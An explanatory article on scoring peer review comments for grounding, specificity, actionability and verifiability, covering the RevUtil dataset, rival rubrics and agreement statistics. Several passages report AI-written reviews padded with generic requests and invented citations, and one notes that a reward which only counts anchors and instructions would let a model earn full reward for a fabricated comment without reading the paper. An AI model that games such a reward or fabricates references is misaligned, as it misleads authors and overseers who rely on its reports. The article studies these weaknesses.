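# Measuring whether peer review comments are specific, grounded and actionable

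## What does it mean for a review comment to be specific, grounded and actionable?

In peer review, researchers read a colleague's unpublished paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. A review includes a verdict, but the part the authors can use is mostly a list of separate criticisms, questions and suggestions, each of which is a review comment. The authors can learn exactly what to fix from some comments but not from others. Researchers, mostly in natural language processing, have begun to measure this difference. They define a few properties, ask people to rate comments on each one, and then build scorers, which are models or procedures that assign the ratings automatically.

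The properties are easiest to tell apart on one criticism written three ways. Suppose a paper presents a new method for forecasting electricity demand. It has four tables, and Table 2 compares the new method with two older ones, linear regression and a seasonal average. (Older methods that serve as a comparison are called baselines.) A reviewer who thinks two baselines too few might write any of these:

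- The vague comment: "The number of baselines is small."
- The Table 2 comment: "Table 2 compares the method only with linear regression and a seasonal average. Gradient-boosted trees often beat both on this kind of data. Please add them, trained on the same years."
- The Table 9 comment: "Table 9 leaves gradient-boosted trees out of the comparison on public holidays. Trees often do well on irregular days. Please add them, trained on the same years." The paper has no Table 9 and no comparison on public holidays.

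*The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) quotes a real review comment close to the vague one: "the number of baselines is a bit small, which degrades its universality and generality". It gets a 2 for actionability on the paper's five-point scale because the authors who receive it can work out that they should add baselines, but not which ones.

### Six properties that come apart

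Grounding is how clearly a comment shows which part of the paper it is about. The Table 2 comment does this with an anchor, the table number. A quotation or a section, line, figure or equation number can also be an anchor. An anchor helps but is not essential. If the forecasting paper has only one comparison of methods, its authors will find the right table from the vague comment too.

Specificity is how exactly the reviewer states what is wrong or missing in the part of the paper the comment addresses. "Table 2 is unconvincing" is fully grounded because it names the table, but it isn't specific because it doesn't identify the problem. In a paper with a dozen comparisons, "One of the comparisons leaves out gradient-boosted trees" is specific but badly grounded. Sadallah and colleagues rate the two properties together on one scale. This is convenient for annotators but makes it harder to see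 which property a comment lacks.

Actionability is how readily the authors can turn a comment into a definite change. Actionability and specificity usually occur together, but not always. For example, a reviewer may point out that the algorithm in Section 3 already appeared in a 2019 paper, and give the reference. The authors know exactly what the problem is and where it is, and they can add the citation, but no edit will make the algorithm new. A comment can also be actionable without being specific. Anyone can carry out the instruction "have a native speaker proofread the paper", but it doesn't refer to any particular part of the paper. It is also generic, meaning it would apply about equally well to many other papers.

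Verifiability is how well a comment supports its claim with reasons, evidence or references. If the Table 2 comment lost its middle sentence, it would be just as grounded, specific and actionable, but the authors would have to trust the reviewer that trees belong in the table. The name is a little misleading, because a supported claim can still be false. The reviewer may cite a study of tree methods and misremember its result, for example. Some comments make no claim that needs support. One comment in the dataset of Sadallah and colleagues asks the authors to correct "know" to "known" on line 148, define a symbol on line 156 and explain the colours in Figure 1. The human annotators gave it top scores for actionability and for grounding and specificity, and labelled it as containing no claim.

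They also gave it top marks for helpfulness, an annotator's overall judgment of a comment's value to the authors, even though they removed comments that only correct typos from their data because such corrections have little value for authors. A small correction with a line number can still score very well on helpfulness because they define it as a summary of the other ratings. In practice, a comment's value to authors can differ from its scores on those ratings. A reviewer who writes "I suspect the whole evaluation answers the wrong question" doesn't point to a specific passage or suggest a fix, but may help the authors more than one who corrects ten typos.

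A comment is correct if the problem it describes exists in the paper. The vague comment is correct, or at least defensible, since two baselines are few. The Table 9 comment has an anchor, a named omission, a reason and an instruction, but it is wrong because the table does not exist. A more ordinary mistake would be to make the Table 2 comment about a paper that does include gradient-boosted trees, but under the name of a software package that the reviewer did not recognise. A person who reads only the comment cannot see either error. The annotators for Sadallah and colleagues rated each comment without the paper, partly because matching comments to passages is difficult. Ratings made this way can separate the vague comment from the Table 2 comment, but not the Table 2 comment from the Table 9 comment.

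### Why score comments and not whole reviews

Most of the public data comes from machine learning conferences, where reviewers fill in a form with several boxes. They typically summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, ask questions and give numerical scores, but the boxes vary. In 2026, for example, AISTATS (a conference on statistics and machine learning) replaced the usual box for strengths and weaknesses with separate assessments of soundness, significance and one further aspect.

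The authors then answer their reviewers in a written reply called the rebuttal. Reviewers may change their minds in the discussion that follows. Before the decision, an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers, writes a meta-review that brings the opinions together. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest of these conferences, released its reviews on July 22 and closed the rebuttal period on July 27. That gives authors only five days to reply, and a comment they cannot locate or interpret uses up some of that time.

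The boxes also have different readers. Sadallah and colleagues took comments only from the sections on weaknesses and discussion because, they point out, the summary and strengths mainly serve the area chair. Within those sections, quality can vary a great deal from one comment to the next. If one review has four comments that score 5, 5, 1 and 1 for actionability, and another has four that all score 3, both average 3. But the first gives the paper's authors two definite changes they can start on right away and two comments they may have to ignore, while the second gives them four half-clear requests. An average also doesn't show the reviewer which sentence to rewrite.

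A person who rates the whole review directly, rather than averaging scores, has to decide how much an omission should count. EASE's *How to Assess Peer Review Quality*, guidance from an association of science editors, describes a reviewer who missed a crucial error in the methods but wrote an otherwise excellent report. Two sensible editors could disagree considerably about how much to lower the score. Scoring comments one at a time leaves that question unanswered, because a criticism that nobody wrote never receives a score.

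### From guidelines to scores

Reviewers have long been advised to write comments with these properties. In its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2026), the neural networks conference ICANN asks reviewers to be detailed and specific and to avoid vague complaints. Sadallah and colleagues collect similar passages from other venues. *Nature* asks reviewers to justify their statements with facts and references, which is verifiability, and the computer vision conference CVPR asks them to be generous with ideas for improvement, which is close to actionability.

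Medical editors were the first to turn such advice into a measuring instrument, which they applied to whole reviews. Susan van Rooyen and colleagues published the Review Quality Instrument in 1999. It has eight questions, which an editor answers on a scale from 1 to 5. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) reproduces it in full. Four questions are about the reviewer's discussion of the importance of the research question and the paper's originality, methods and interpretation of the results. One is about tone. The other three are early versions of the comment-level properties: whether the reviewer made "specific useful comments" on the writing, tables and figures, whether the comments were constructive, and whether the reviewer supported them with examples from the paper. In one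 version of the instrument, the overall score is the mean of the first seven answers, which leaves out tone.

This instrument works reasonably well for comparing groups of reviewers. Kowalczuk and colleagues had editors rate 800 reports from three biomedical journals, and found that reviewers suggested by authors wrote reports of about the same quality as other reviewers' reports, but were much more likely to recommend acceptance. However, an editor who answers "3" to the question about specific comments doesn't record which comments were specific. Like ratings made without the paper, the instrument also measures whether a reviewer addressed a topic, not whether the reviewer was right about it. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* describes this last limitation explicitly.

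Biomedical journals have used many instruments to assess review quality, with little agreement on what they measure. *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* (Superchi, González and colleagues, 2019) found 24 of them, dating from 1985 to 2017, none of which defined quality. *Development of ARCADIA*, which describes a later instrument, defines it as the extent to which a report helps editors decide fairly and helps authors improve the manuscript. A review can do one well and the other badly. For example, a blunt, well-argued case for rejection may be all an editor needs but give the authors little help with revision.

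Comment-level scoring mostly keeps the second job and drops the first. Anna Severin and colleagues took a step towards it in 2022 by labelling single sentences yes or no for each property, using one annotator. Sadallah and colleagues moved to whole comments, which may run to several sentences, and used graded scales and three annotators. They chose the comment as the unit because it gives an annotator the minimum context needed to judge the properties. In the Table 2 comment, for example, the first sentence provides the grounding, the second provides the support and the third provides the action.

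### Why AI-written reviews made this urgent

Conferences were already short of careful reviewing before language models could write reviews. Submissions to ICML, another large machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some ICML papers and reviewers either to a ban on large language models (LLMs) or to a policy that allowed limited help, such as polishing text. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% of those under the ban reported using an LLM. Estimates from detection software put the share of human-written reviews at 37.0% under the permissive policy and 52.2% under the ban.

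Area chairs rated the quality of reviews under the permissive policy only 0.08 points higher than under the other policy, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and greater length explained part of that difference. The policy may have had little effect on quality, or one rating per review may be too coarse to detect a change in the comments. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that comments do change when AI writes them. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference as written entirely by AI. Pangram sells the detector and so has an interest in the result, but in its own check on reviews from 2022, the detector labelled no human review as fully AI-generated. Emi describes the AI reviews as longer than human ones and padded with shallow requests, such as a bigger test set or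 more examples. Those requests could be made of almost any machine learning paper. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (*Nature*, 2025) reports that authors at the same conference complained of long, vague feedback and invented citations. A comment with an invented citation can be specific but ungrounded, and some reviewers had presumably not checked the comments they submitted.

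AI reviews are not inherently generic. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried. They also cite two recent comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. A long, fluent, well-organised review used to be some evidence that a person had spent time on the paper, but it is now very weak evidence of that. The volume of feedback also keeps growing, and people cannot rate all of it by hand. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to each of 22,977 papers, and Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, offer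 authors automated feedback that they describe as "actionable".

One substitute is an LLM judge, a large language model that receives instructions and a text and returns a score or a preference. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that King and Worthington's judge, GPT-5.5, ranked the AI review above the human one in every pair, while three former journal editors, who saw ten randomly chosen pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the gap is reason enough to compare a judge with people before relying on it.

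Another substitute is a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model trained further on examples of one task. Sadallah and colleagues fine-tuned small models on rated comments to score comments. Fine-tuning can also produce models that write reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called OpenReviewer, which was trained on 79,000 expert reviews.

A score can also be used to train the model whose reviews it measures. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Wu and colleagues describe a system, Remor, whose reward combines several qualities of a review, including actionable suggestions. If a reward counts anchors, reasons and instructions without checking them against the paper, the Table 9 comment gets the same reward as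 the Table 2 comment, even though a model can write the Table 9 comment without reading the paper.

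## How is a single comment turned into a score?

Before rating comments, someone has to decide which parts of the review to use and where each comment starts and ends. Different choices can give the same review different scores, even with the same rating scale. Sadallah and colleagues published their whole procedure with their dataset, RevUtil, in which people rated 1,430 comments and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 10,000.

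### Splitting the review

A program splits the review's sections on weaknesses and questions at each mark that starts a list item, such as a dash, a bullet, a number or a label like "W2". It joins pieces of fewer than five words together. It then removes comments that only correct typos, comments about the discussion after the rebuttal, text that doesn't start with a list mark, and anything shorter than 10 words or longer than about 100.

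This left 207,187 comments from 60,084 reviews. Sadallah and colleagues checked a random 100 and found that the program had split 94 correctly. Its mistakes included fragments that made no sense on their own.

The check covers only comments that the program kept. A review written in ordinary paragraphs yields no comments, however good it is, and the length limit removes some of the most fully argued ones. Sadallah and colleagues don't consider these losses significant, because they wanted a collection of good examples. The losses would be a serious problem for a conference that wanted to score all its reviews, or for anyone comparing different years. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* that ICLR gave reviewers a single text box from 2018 to 2021 and a structured form from 2023. A rule that depends on lists might keep more of the newer reviews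 for reasons unrelated to quality.

Paragraphs are hard to split because punctuation doesn't show where one criticism ends. "Table 2 is thin and I couldn't follow the proof" contains two criticisms in one sentence, while the Table 2 comment about the forecasting paper contains one criticism spread over three sentences. Kuznetsov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, turn every review into a list without changing its content. They tested this on 30 reviews by matching sentences automatically. About 95% of the sentences in the lists had a match in the original reviews, and 88% of the original sentences had a match in the lists. Two people then looked at the results and found no invented or missing content. Most mismatches came from errors in splitting sentences or from section headings, which the model was supposed to drop. The test was small, but it suggests that a good model can recover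 comments that RevUtil's rule would discard.

*RBTACT* (Wu, Ma et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps the reviewer's own list items where there are any, and otherwise uses GPT-5 to split the text into points that each make sense on their own. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke et al., 2026) uses a program to cut the text at line breaks and at words such as "However", then a language model to group the pieces that express the same opinion. If an opinion seems to belong to several categories, such as experiments and writing, it goes through a second, finer split.

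Researchers also disagree about how small a comment should be. *ReAct* (Choudhary, Modani and Maurya, 2022) treats every sentence as a comment. This is simple, but it separates "Please add them, trained on the same years" from the sentence that explains what "them" means. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI reviewers with human ones, allows only one point per comment and splits any sentence that contains two. It would make three comments out of the RevUtil comment that corrects a word, asks for a definition and asks about the colours in a figure. It also keeps the summary and the strengths, so a compliment gets its own score.

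### Deciding whether there is a claim

Before rating a comment's verifiability, RevUtil's annotators decide whether it makes a claim. Sadallah and colleagues define a claim as a subjective statement, such as an opinion, a judgment of quality, a request for a change, or a conclusion that goes beyond the facts in the paper. A claim can also be implicit. "Important methods like X are not discussed" implies that the paper should discuss X, so the reviewer should give a reason. Compliments, plain facts and requests for clarification are not claims. Annotators give a comment without a claim an X for verifiability and score its other aspects as usual. This is fairer than giving it a 1, since a reviewer who asks which year the data comes from has made no claim that needs support.

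Claims are hard to tell apart from plain facts, and annotators often disagreed about which was which. Under the guidelines, a remark that something is missing is a plain fact if it doesn't suggest a change, but reviewers rarely mention missing things except to suggest one. The guidelines' examples of comments without a claim include a remark that an algorithm is slow because its running time grows with the square of the input size. Many people would call that a judgment with a reason attached, which is what verifiability is meant to measure.

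### RevUtil's four scales

The annotators then rate each comment from 1 to 5 on four scales:

| Score | Actionability | Grounding and specificity | Verifiability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No action that the authors could infer | No link to any part of the paper, and no definite problem | A claim with no support | No meaningful weakness or suggestion |
| 2 | An implicit, vague action | Authors can only guess the part, and the problem is unclear | Some support, but vague or insufficient | A weakness, but with minimal guidance |
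| 3 | An explicit but vague action | Authors can only guess the part, but the problem is clear | Partial support, without key examples, explanations or references | A weakness, but without enough depth or detail |
| 4 | An implicit but concrete action | The part is clear, but the problem is not | Sufficient support with minor gaps | Clear, actionable feedback that could go further |
| 5 | An explicit, concrete action | Both the part and the problem are clear | Thorough, explicit support | A thorough criticism with detailed suggestions |

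The actionability scale combines two yes-or-no questions. An action is explicit if the reviewer states it and implicit if the authors have to infer it. It is concrete if the authors know how to carry it out and vague if they don't. If "explicit" and "concrete" each equal 1 for yes and 0 for no, then any comment with an action in it scores

2 + explicit + 2 × concrete.

Concreteness counts double because, as Sadallah and colleagues argue, authors can often work out an action that nobody stated, but they can't carry out one they don't understand. In their examples, "You should address the lack of technical novelty in this paper" gets a 3 because it is a direct instruction that doesn't tell the authors how to follow it. A comment mentioning that other researchers have been comparing their results with baselines X and Y gets a 4. The authors know which two baselines to add, even though the reviewer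 never asks for them. A question can also be explicit. "What will happen if you use the evaluation metric X instead of Y?" gets a 5 because the authors can try it.

Grounding and specificity follow the same pattern, except that full grounding counts double. A comment gets at least a 2 if the authors can make some guess about which part of the paper it addresses, 2 more points if they can be sure, and 1 more if the problem is clear. Sadallah and colleagues reason that authors need to find the right part before anything else. Under this scheme, "Table 2 is unconvincing" gets a 4, while "One of the comparisons leaves out gradient-boosted trees" gets a 3 if the paper has a dozen comparisons. That order is more debatable than the one for actionability, because the authors could check a dozen comparisons in a few minutes but might never guess what the reviewer found unconvincing about Table 2.

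Someone who knows the scale can tell from a single 3 or 4 which half is missing, but an average hides this.

Verifiability has no such structure. Annotators judge how complete the support looks, and may accept common knowledge in the field as support. A bad argument can still score well. In the guidelines' example of a 4, a reviewer says a statistical analysis seems incorrect because its p-values don't meet the usual threshold for significance. But a p-value above the threshold only means that the result isn't significant, not that the analysis was done wrong.

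There is no formula for combining the other three ratings into helpfulness, so annotators decide for themselves how much each one matters.

### One comment on all four scales

One RevUtil comment comes from a NeurIPS review of a paper that changed the learning rate during training. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each training step. The reviewer says the competing methods used a fixed rate, so comparing the new method directly with their published numbers is "unfair". The reviewer suggests reproducing the competitors' results in the same setting and adds that the code for most recent methods is public.

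At least two of the three annotators agreed on each human score below. Only GPT-4o wrote down reasons for its scores, but the definitions show how the annotators could have reached theirs.

- Actionability: 5 from people, 5 from GPT-4o. The action is explicit (rerun the competing methods) and concrete (use the same training setting and the released code).
- Grounding and specificity: 5 from people, 3 from GPT-4o. The problem is clear, but the reviewer doesn't name a table or section. RevUtil's rules don't require a name if the authors can tell which part is meant, and these authors surely know where they compared their method with published numbers. GPT-4o called the comment weakly grounded. Because grounding counts double, that one judgment costs two points.
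- Verifiability: 4 from people, 3 from GPT-4o. The reviewer gives a reason for calling the comparison unfair, but no evidence that the learning rate makes much difference to the results. This can pass for a minor gap or a missing key element, depending on the rater.
- Helpfulness: 5 from people, 4 from GPT-4o. GPT-4o wanted more guidance on how to carry out the suggestion, although it had praised the comment's detailed guidance when it rated actionability. It rated each property in a separate request, so it had no earlier answer to be consistent with.

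None of these scores depends on whether the competing methods really used a fixed learning rate.

### How other scales divide the same properties

Choudhary and colleagues use a simpler label. Five annotators mark each sentence as actionable or not, and the majority label is used. The label is meant to help authors find sentences that require some action from them, whether or not those sentences explain what to do. Choudhary and colleagues treated it as noise when annotators marked a shortcoming as not actionable. By that standard, "The number of baselines is small" is as actionable as a request for a named baseline. A second label gives the sentence's type: agreement, disagreement, question, suggestion, shortcoming, fact or other. Together, the labels separate complaints from suggestions, but not vague suggestions from detailed ones. Sadallah and colleagues also tried yes-or-no labels at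 first, but dropped them because the task needed finer distinctions.

The rubric for RbtAct, a model that Wu and colleagues trained to write review comments, has five points like RevUtil's but is stricter about actionability. A 5 requires a short plan with steps, places in the paper, settings or tests, and the outcome that would resolve the issue. The Table 2 comment gets a 5 on RevUtil's scale but at most a 4 here, because the reviewer doesn't say what result would resolve the issue. To earn the last point, the reviewer could add, "If the trees come within 1% of your error, please tone down the claim in the abstract." A step that the reviewer implies but doesn't describe gets a 2 on RbtAct's scale, so the remark about baselines X and Y could drop from 4 on RevUtil's scale to 2. Requiring a success criterion makes sense for experiments, but less for small corrections such as changing "know"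 to "known".

Wu and colleagues rate specificity and groundedness separately, but define them differently from Sadallah and colleagues. Their specificity score mostly measures whether a comment points to exact passages, figures, metrics or settings, which is close to grounding in RevUtil. Their groundedness score measures whether the paper supports the comment, and a comment that the paper contradicts gets a 1. Raters see the relevant parts of the paper, so they can catch such contradictions. The Table 9 comment would score well on specificity but get a 1 for groundedness, because the table doesn't exist.

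Phan and colleagues rate each comment from 0 to 2 on five scales: actionability, specificity, justification, solution and tone. They then add up the marks and divide by 10. Justification resembles verifiability but has no option for a comment without a claim, so a simple question can lose marks for lacking evidence. Actionability and solution overlap heavily. In the rubric's example of a 2 for actionability, the reviewer tells the authors to add a named method on a named dataset, and in its example of a 2 for solution, the reviewer also tells them to add a named method. A reviewer can therefore earn 4 of the 10 marks with the same few words. Tone is worth up to 2 marks, so an encouraging comment with no content can still score 0.2.

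PRISM also has a separate measure of how well a review supports its points. A language model splits the review into short units and labels each one a claim or a premise, which is a statement that supports a claim. It then gives each premise a 0 if it is vague, a 1 if it refers to something in the paper, or a 2 if it refers to outside work. Phan and colleagues calculate two ratios:

- the premise ratio: the number of premises divided by the number of units
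- the grounding score: the premises' total marks divided by the maximum they could have earned.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the premise ratio and the grounding score, an average that stays low if either number is low. In the paper's worked example, a reviewer claims that three training runs are too few to give statistical confidence. The excerpt has one claim and three premises, marked 0, 1 and 2. The premise ratio is 3/4 = 0.75, the grounding score is 3/6 = 0.5, and the final score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

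The premise that earns a 2 is that a competing method makes an assumption that the paper's method doesn't need. Even if true, this has nothing to do with the number of training runs. The marks depend on what a premise refers to, not on whether it supports the claim. References to outside work also score higher than references to the paper itself, so a reviewer who quotes the paper's Table 2 gets half the marks of one who names a well-known benchmark. RevUtil would credit the table number under grounding and the outside reference under verifiability, without ranking one above the other.

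### From comment scores to a review score

Averaging is the most common way to combine comment scores, and Phan and colleagues use it for their five scales. An average measures density, the amount of a quality per comment, so any comment that scores below the rest lowers it. Suppose a review has two criticisms that score 0.8 each. The reviewer adds "The paper is a pleasure to read", which gets 2 for tone and 0 for everything else, or 0.2 overall. The review's average falls from 0.8 to 0.6, although the authors still receive the same two criticisms.

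Kuznetsov and colleagues score a whole review by averaging six numbers with equal weight, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two are the average actionability and average grounding of the review's critical comments. The other four are counts of its characters, main points, requests and explicit references to parts of the paper, and these never fall as a review gets longer. The highest-scoring review in their sample, at 0.91, was ten pages long, and the reviewed paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship. The lowest score, 0, went to a review that read "I will add it tomorrow". The formula scores these extremes correctly, but Kuznetsov and colleagues call the best way to combine the measurements an open problem.

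Dividing a count by the length of the review is a third option, and the three methods can disagree about which of two reviews is better. Here are two invented reviews with their actionability scores on RevUtil's scale:

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of its comments | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2 |
| Length | 160 words | 200 words |
| Average score | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Comments that score 4 or 5 | 2 | 3 |
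| Such comments per 100 words | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Review A has the higher average, but Review B has the higher count and the higher count per 100 words. Adding a 100-word summary of the paper to Review B would lower its count per 100 words to 1.0, below Review A's, without changing the other two results. Deleting Review B's three vague comments instead would raise its average to 5.0, although the paper's authors would get less feedback.

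A count best measures how much usable advice the authors received. An average is better for judging how carefully a reviewer writes each comment, and a count per 100 words shows how much the authors have to read to get the advice. All three also depend on how the review was split into comments. If one of Review A's comments contains three concrete requests, a splitter that allows only one point per comment turns it into three comments. Review A then has four comments that score 4 or 5 and also beats Review B on the count, even though its text is unchanged.

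## Do people agree when they label comments?

Averages, counts and densities are all computed from scores that someone assigned to individual comments. If three qualified readers give one comment a 2, a 3 and a 5 for actionability, anything computed from those ratings depends partly on who did the rating. Researchers who build datasets therefore have several people label the same comments independently, and report how well the labels match. Published agreement ranges from excellent to barely better than chance, but much of that variation comes from the choice of statistic and task rather than from the annotators.

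### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of comments to which two people give the same label. It has two weaknesses. People who label at random will still agree some of the time, and on a five-point scale, it treats a 4 and a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 and a 5.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

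Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Quadratic-weighted kappa also takes account of distance. It squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of 1 costs 1 and a gap of 4 costs 16:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

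Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara score the same five comments for actionability:

| Comment | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Ann and Ben give the same score only once, but never differ by more than a point. Their squared gaps are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.8. The average squared gap expected by chance, found by pairing each of Ann's scores with each of Ben's, is 4. Their weighted kappa is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8.

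Ann and Cara match on three comments out of five but put the other two at opposite ends of the scale. Their average squared gap is 32/5 = 6.4, so their weighted kappa is 1 − 6.4/4 = −0.6. Plain kappa ranks the pairs the other way round, with 0 for Ann and Ben and 0.5 for Ann and Cara. Weighting makes more sense here, because the authors would hardly notice the difference between Ann's scores and Ben's.

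Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement. It estimates expected disagreement from everyone's pooled labels, and it works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped some comments. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. With squared differences, Ann and Ben get an alpha of 0.82. Fleiss' kappa, used for several of the datasets below, extends plain kappa to more than two annotators.

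Spearman correlation measures whether two people put the comments in the same order. It replaces each person's scores with ranks and correlates the ranks, so it ignores whether one person is consistently harsher. If Ann gives four comments 2, 3, 4 and 5 while Dan gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their Spearman correlation is 1, although they never give the same score. Their weighted kappa is 0.71. Dan's scores would work for finding the weakest comments in a review, but not for flagging every comment that scores below 3.

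### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa can be low even when two people agree on most comments, if nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 comments is correct. They agree on 90, and each labels 5 of the other 10 "correct". If they agree that 45 comments are correct and 45 are incorrect, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If they agree that 89 are correct and 1 is incorrect, each person has answered "correct" 94 times, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 and kappa drops to 0.11.

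This happened in a study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. (They are not the team that ran the ICML experiment.) They had 45 scientists rate separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers:

| Question | Criticisms compared | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
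|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? (yes or no) | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Is it significant? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? (yes or no) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance, but its correction is small when one label dominates, which is why Kim and colleagues use it as their main measure. They also use the popular verbal grades for agreement that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On those grades, agreement about evidence is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1 for the same 583 pairs of labels.

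AC1 is the better guide to whether two scientists will usually give the same answer, but the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which comments are bad. In the invented example, at least one person called 11 comments incorrect, and both did so for only one of them. Assuming both sets of raters were about equally strict, the scientists' figures imply that they found the evidence sufficient about 93% of the time. The figures also imply that, of the criticisms at least one scientist found badly supported, both did so for only about one in ten. For correctness, the corresponding figure is about one in five. This matters to anyone who wants to find the bad comments, and not just confirm that most are fine.

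*ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that keeps a log of evidence as it reads. In an audit of only six papers, annotators judged whether the log entries cited for each point supported it. They agreed 95% of the time, but kappa was 0.66, again because the labels were skewed.

### How RevUtil's annotators did

Sadallah and colleagues recruited annotators for RevUtil through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Candidates had to be native English speakers who had, or were studying for, a PhD in computer science or information technology. Two of the authors independently labelled a set of comments, then settled their differences to produce reference labels. Then 48 candidates took part in three trial studies, and the team hired the two whose labels were closest to the reference. These two and the paper's main author each labelled all 1,430 comments, in batches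 of 100 to 200 to avoid fatigue.

The agreement figures below are averages over the three pairs of annotators, except for alpha, which covers all three annotators together. The last two columns come from counts on the *RevUtil_human* Hugging Face page, where anyone can download the data.

| Property | Weighted kappa | Spearman | Alpha | All three agree | All three differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
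| Actionability | 0.614 | 0.598 | 0.561 | 31% | 16% |
| Grounding and specificity | 0.435 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 40% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 0.495 | 0.479 | 0.458 | 13% | 28% |
| Helpfulness | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.469 | 21% | 22% |

Grounding and specificity has the lowest kappa of the four scales, and Sadallah and colleagues conclude that it is the most subjective. Yet the annotators were unanimous on it more often than on any other scale. Skewed scores probably explain part of this contradiction. Among comments on which at least two annotators agreed, 72% got a 5 for grounding and specificity, compared with 61% for actionability and 46% for helpfulness. When most scores are 5, the gap expected by chance between annotators' scores is small, so each real disagreement lowers kappa more.

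Sadallah and colleagues' choice of annotators probably raised all these figures. Out of 48 people, they hired the two who already read comments most like they did, and the third annotator was one of the paper's authors. The figures therefore show how well three people who share an understanding of the rubric can apply it. Three researchers picked at random, or researchers whose own papers were reviewed, might agree less.

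### Claims are the weak point

The first step in rating a comment's verifiability is deciding whether it makes a claim. Sadallah and colleagues measure agreement on this step with F1, which is 1 if two people pick out exactly the same comments and 0 if their picks don't overlap. The average was only 0.189.

Most of the disagreement came from one annotator, called Y in the paper. The other two, X and Z, had an F1 of 0.404 with each other, while Y's was 0.086 with Z and 0.078 with X. Sadallah and colleagues argue that Y's labels make agreement look worse than it was. That is fair, but 0.404 is still poor for two carefully selected people answering a yes-or-no question.

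The weighted kappa of 0.495 for verifiability doesn't reflect disagreement about whether a comment makes a claim, because the calculation leaves out "no claim" labels. It measures agreement about how well a claim is supported, only among annotators who agree that there is one. The counts of unanimous comments do include "no claim" labels, which helps explain why all three annotators agreed on only 13% of comments.

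### Why dropping disputed comments raises agreement

When Sadallah and colleagues exclude comments to which all three annotators gave different labels, weighted kappa rises to 0.718 for actionability, 0.517 for grounding and specificity, 0.665 for verifiability and 0.664 for helpfulness.

We learn little about the annotators from an increase like this. Three annotators form three pairs, and the filter removes every comment on which all three pairs disagree. At least one pair agrees on each remaining comment, so the share of agreeing pairs has to go up.

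Dropping comments that get three different scores raises kappa even when the scores are random. If three people score comments at random on a five-point scale, with each score equally likely, their expected weighted kappa is 0, and all three scores will differ on 48% of the comments. Dropping those comments raises the expected kappa of the rest to 0.23.

Keeping only comments with a majority score doesn't remove the worst disagreements. It drops a comment with scores of 1, 2 and 3, whose average squared gap is 2, and keeps one with scores of 1, 1 and 5, whose average squared gap is 10.7. The filter is reasonable if a test needs one answer per comment, but the kappa for the full set is the one that measures how much the annotators agreed.

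Choudhary and colleagues found a smaller rise in agreement in ReAct, their dataset of review sentences. When they left out the 91 most disputed of the 1,250 sentences, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.52 for whether a sentence is actionable, and from 0.53 to 0.57 for its type.

Among comments without a majority score for grounding and specificity, Sadallah and colleagues found that 40.3% of the gaps between two annotators were one point and 36% were two points. They interpreted this as a general trend of agreement. But the annotators did little better than chance on these comments, since three different scores picked at random from 1 to 5 would have 40% of their gaps at one point and 30% at two.

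### What annotators disagree about

Sadallah and colleagues read 40 comments on which all three annotators differed, ten for each property, and each property had its own typical dispute.

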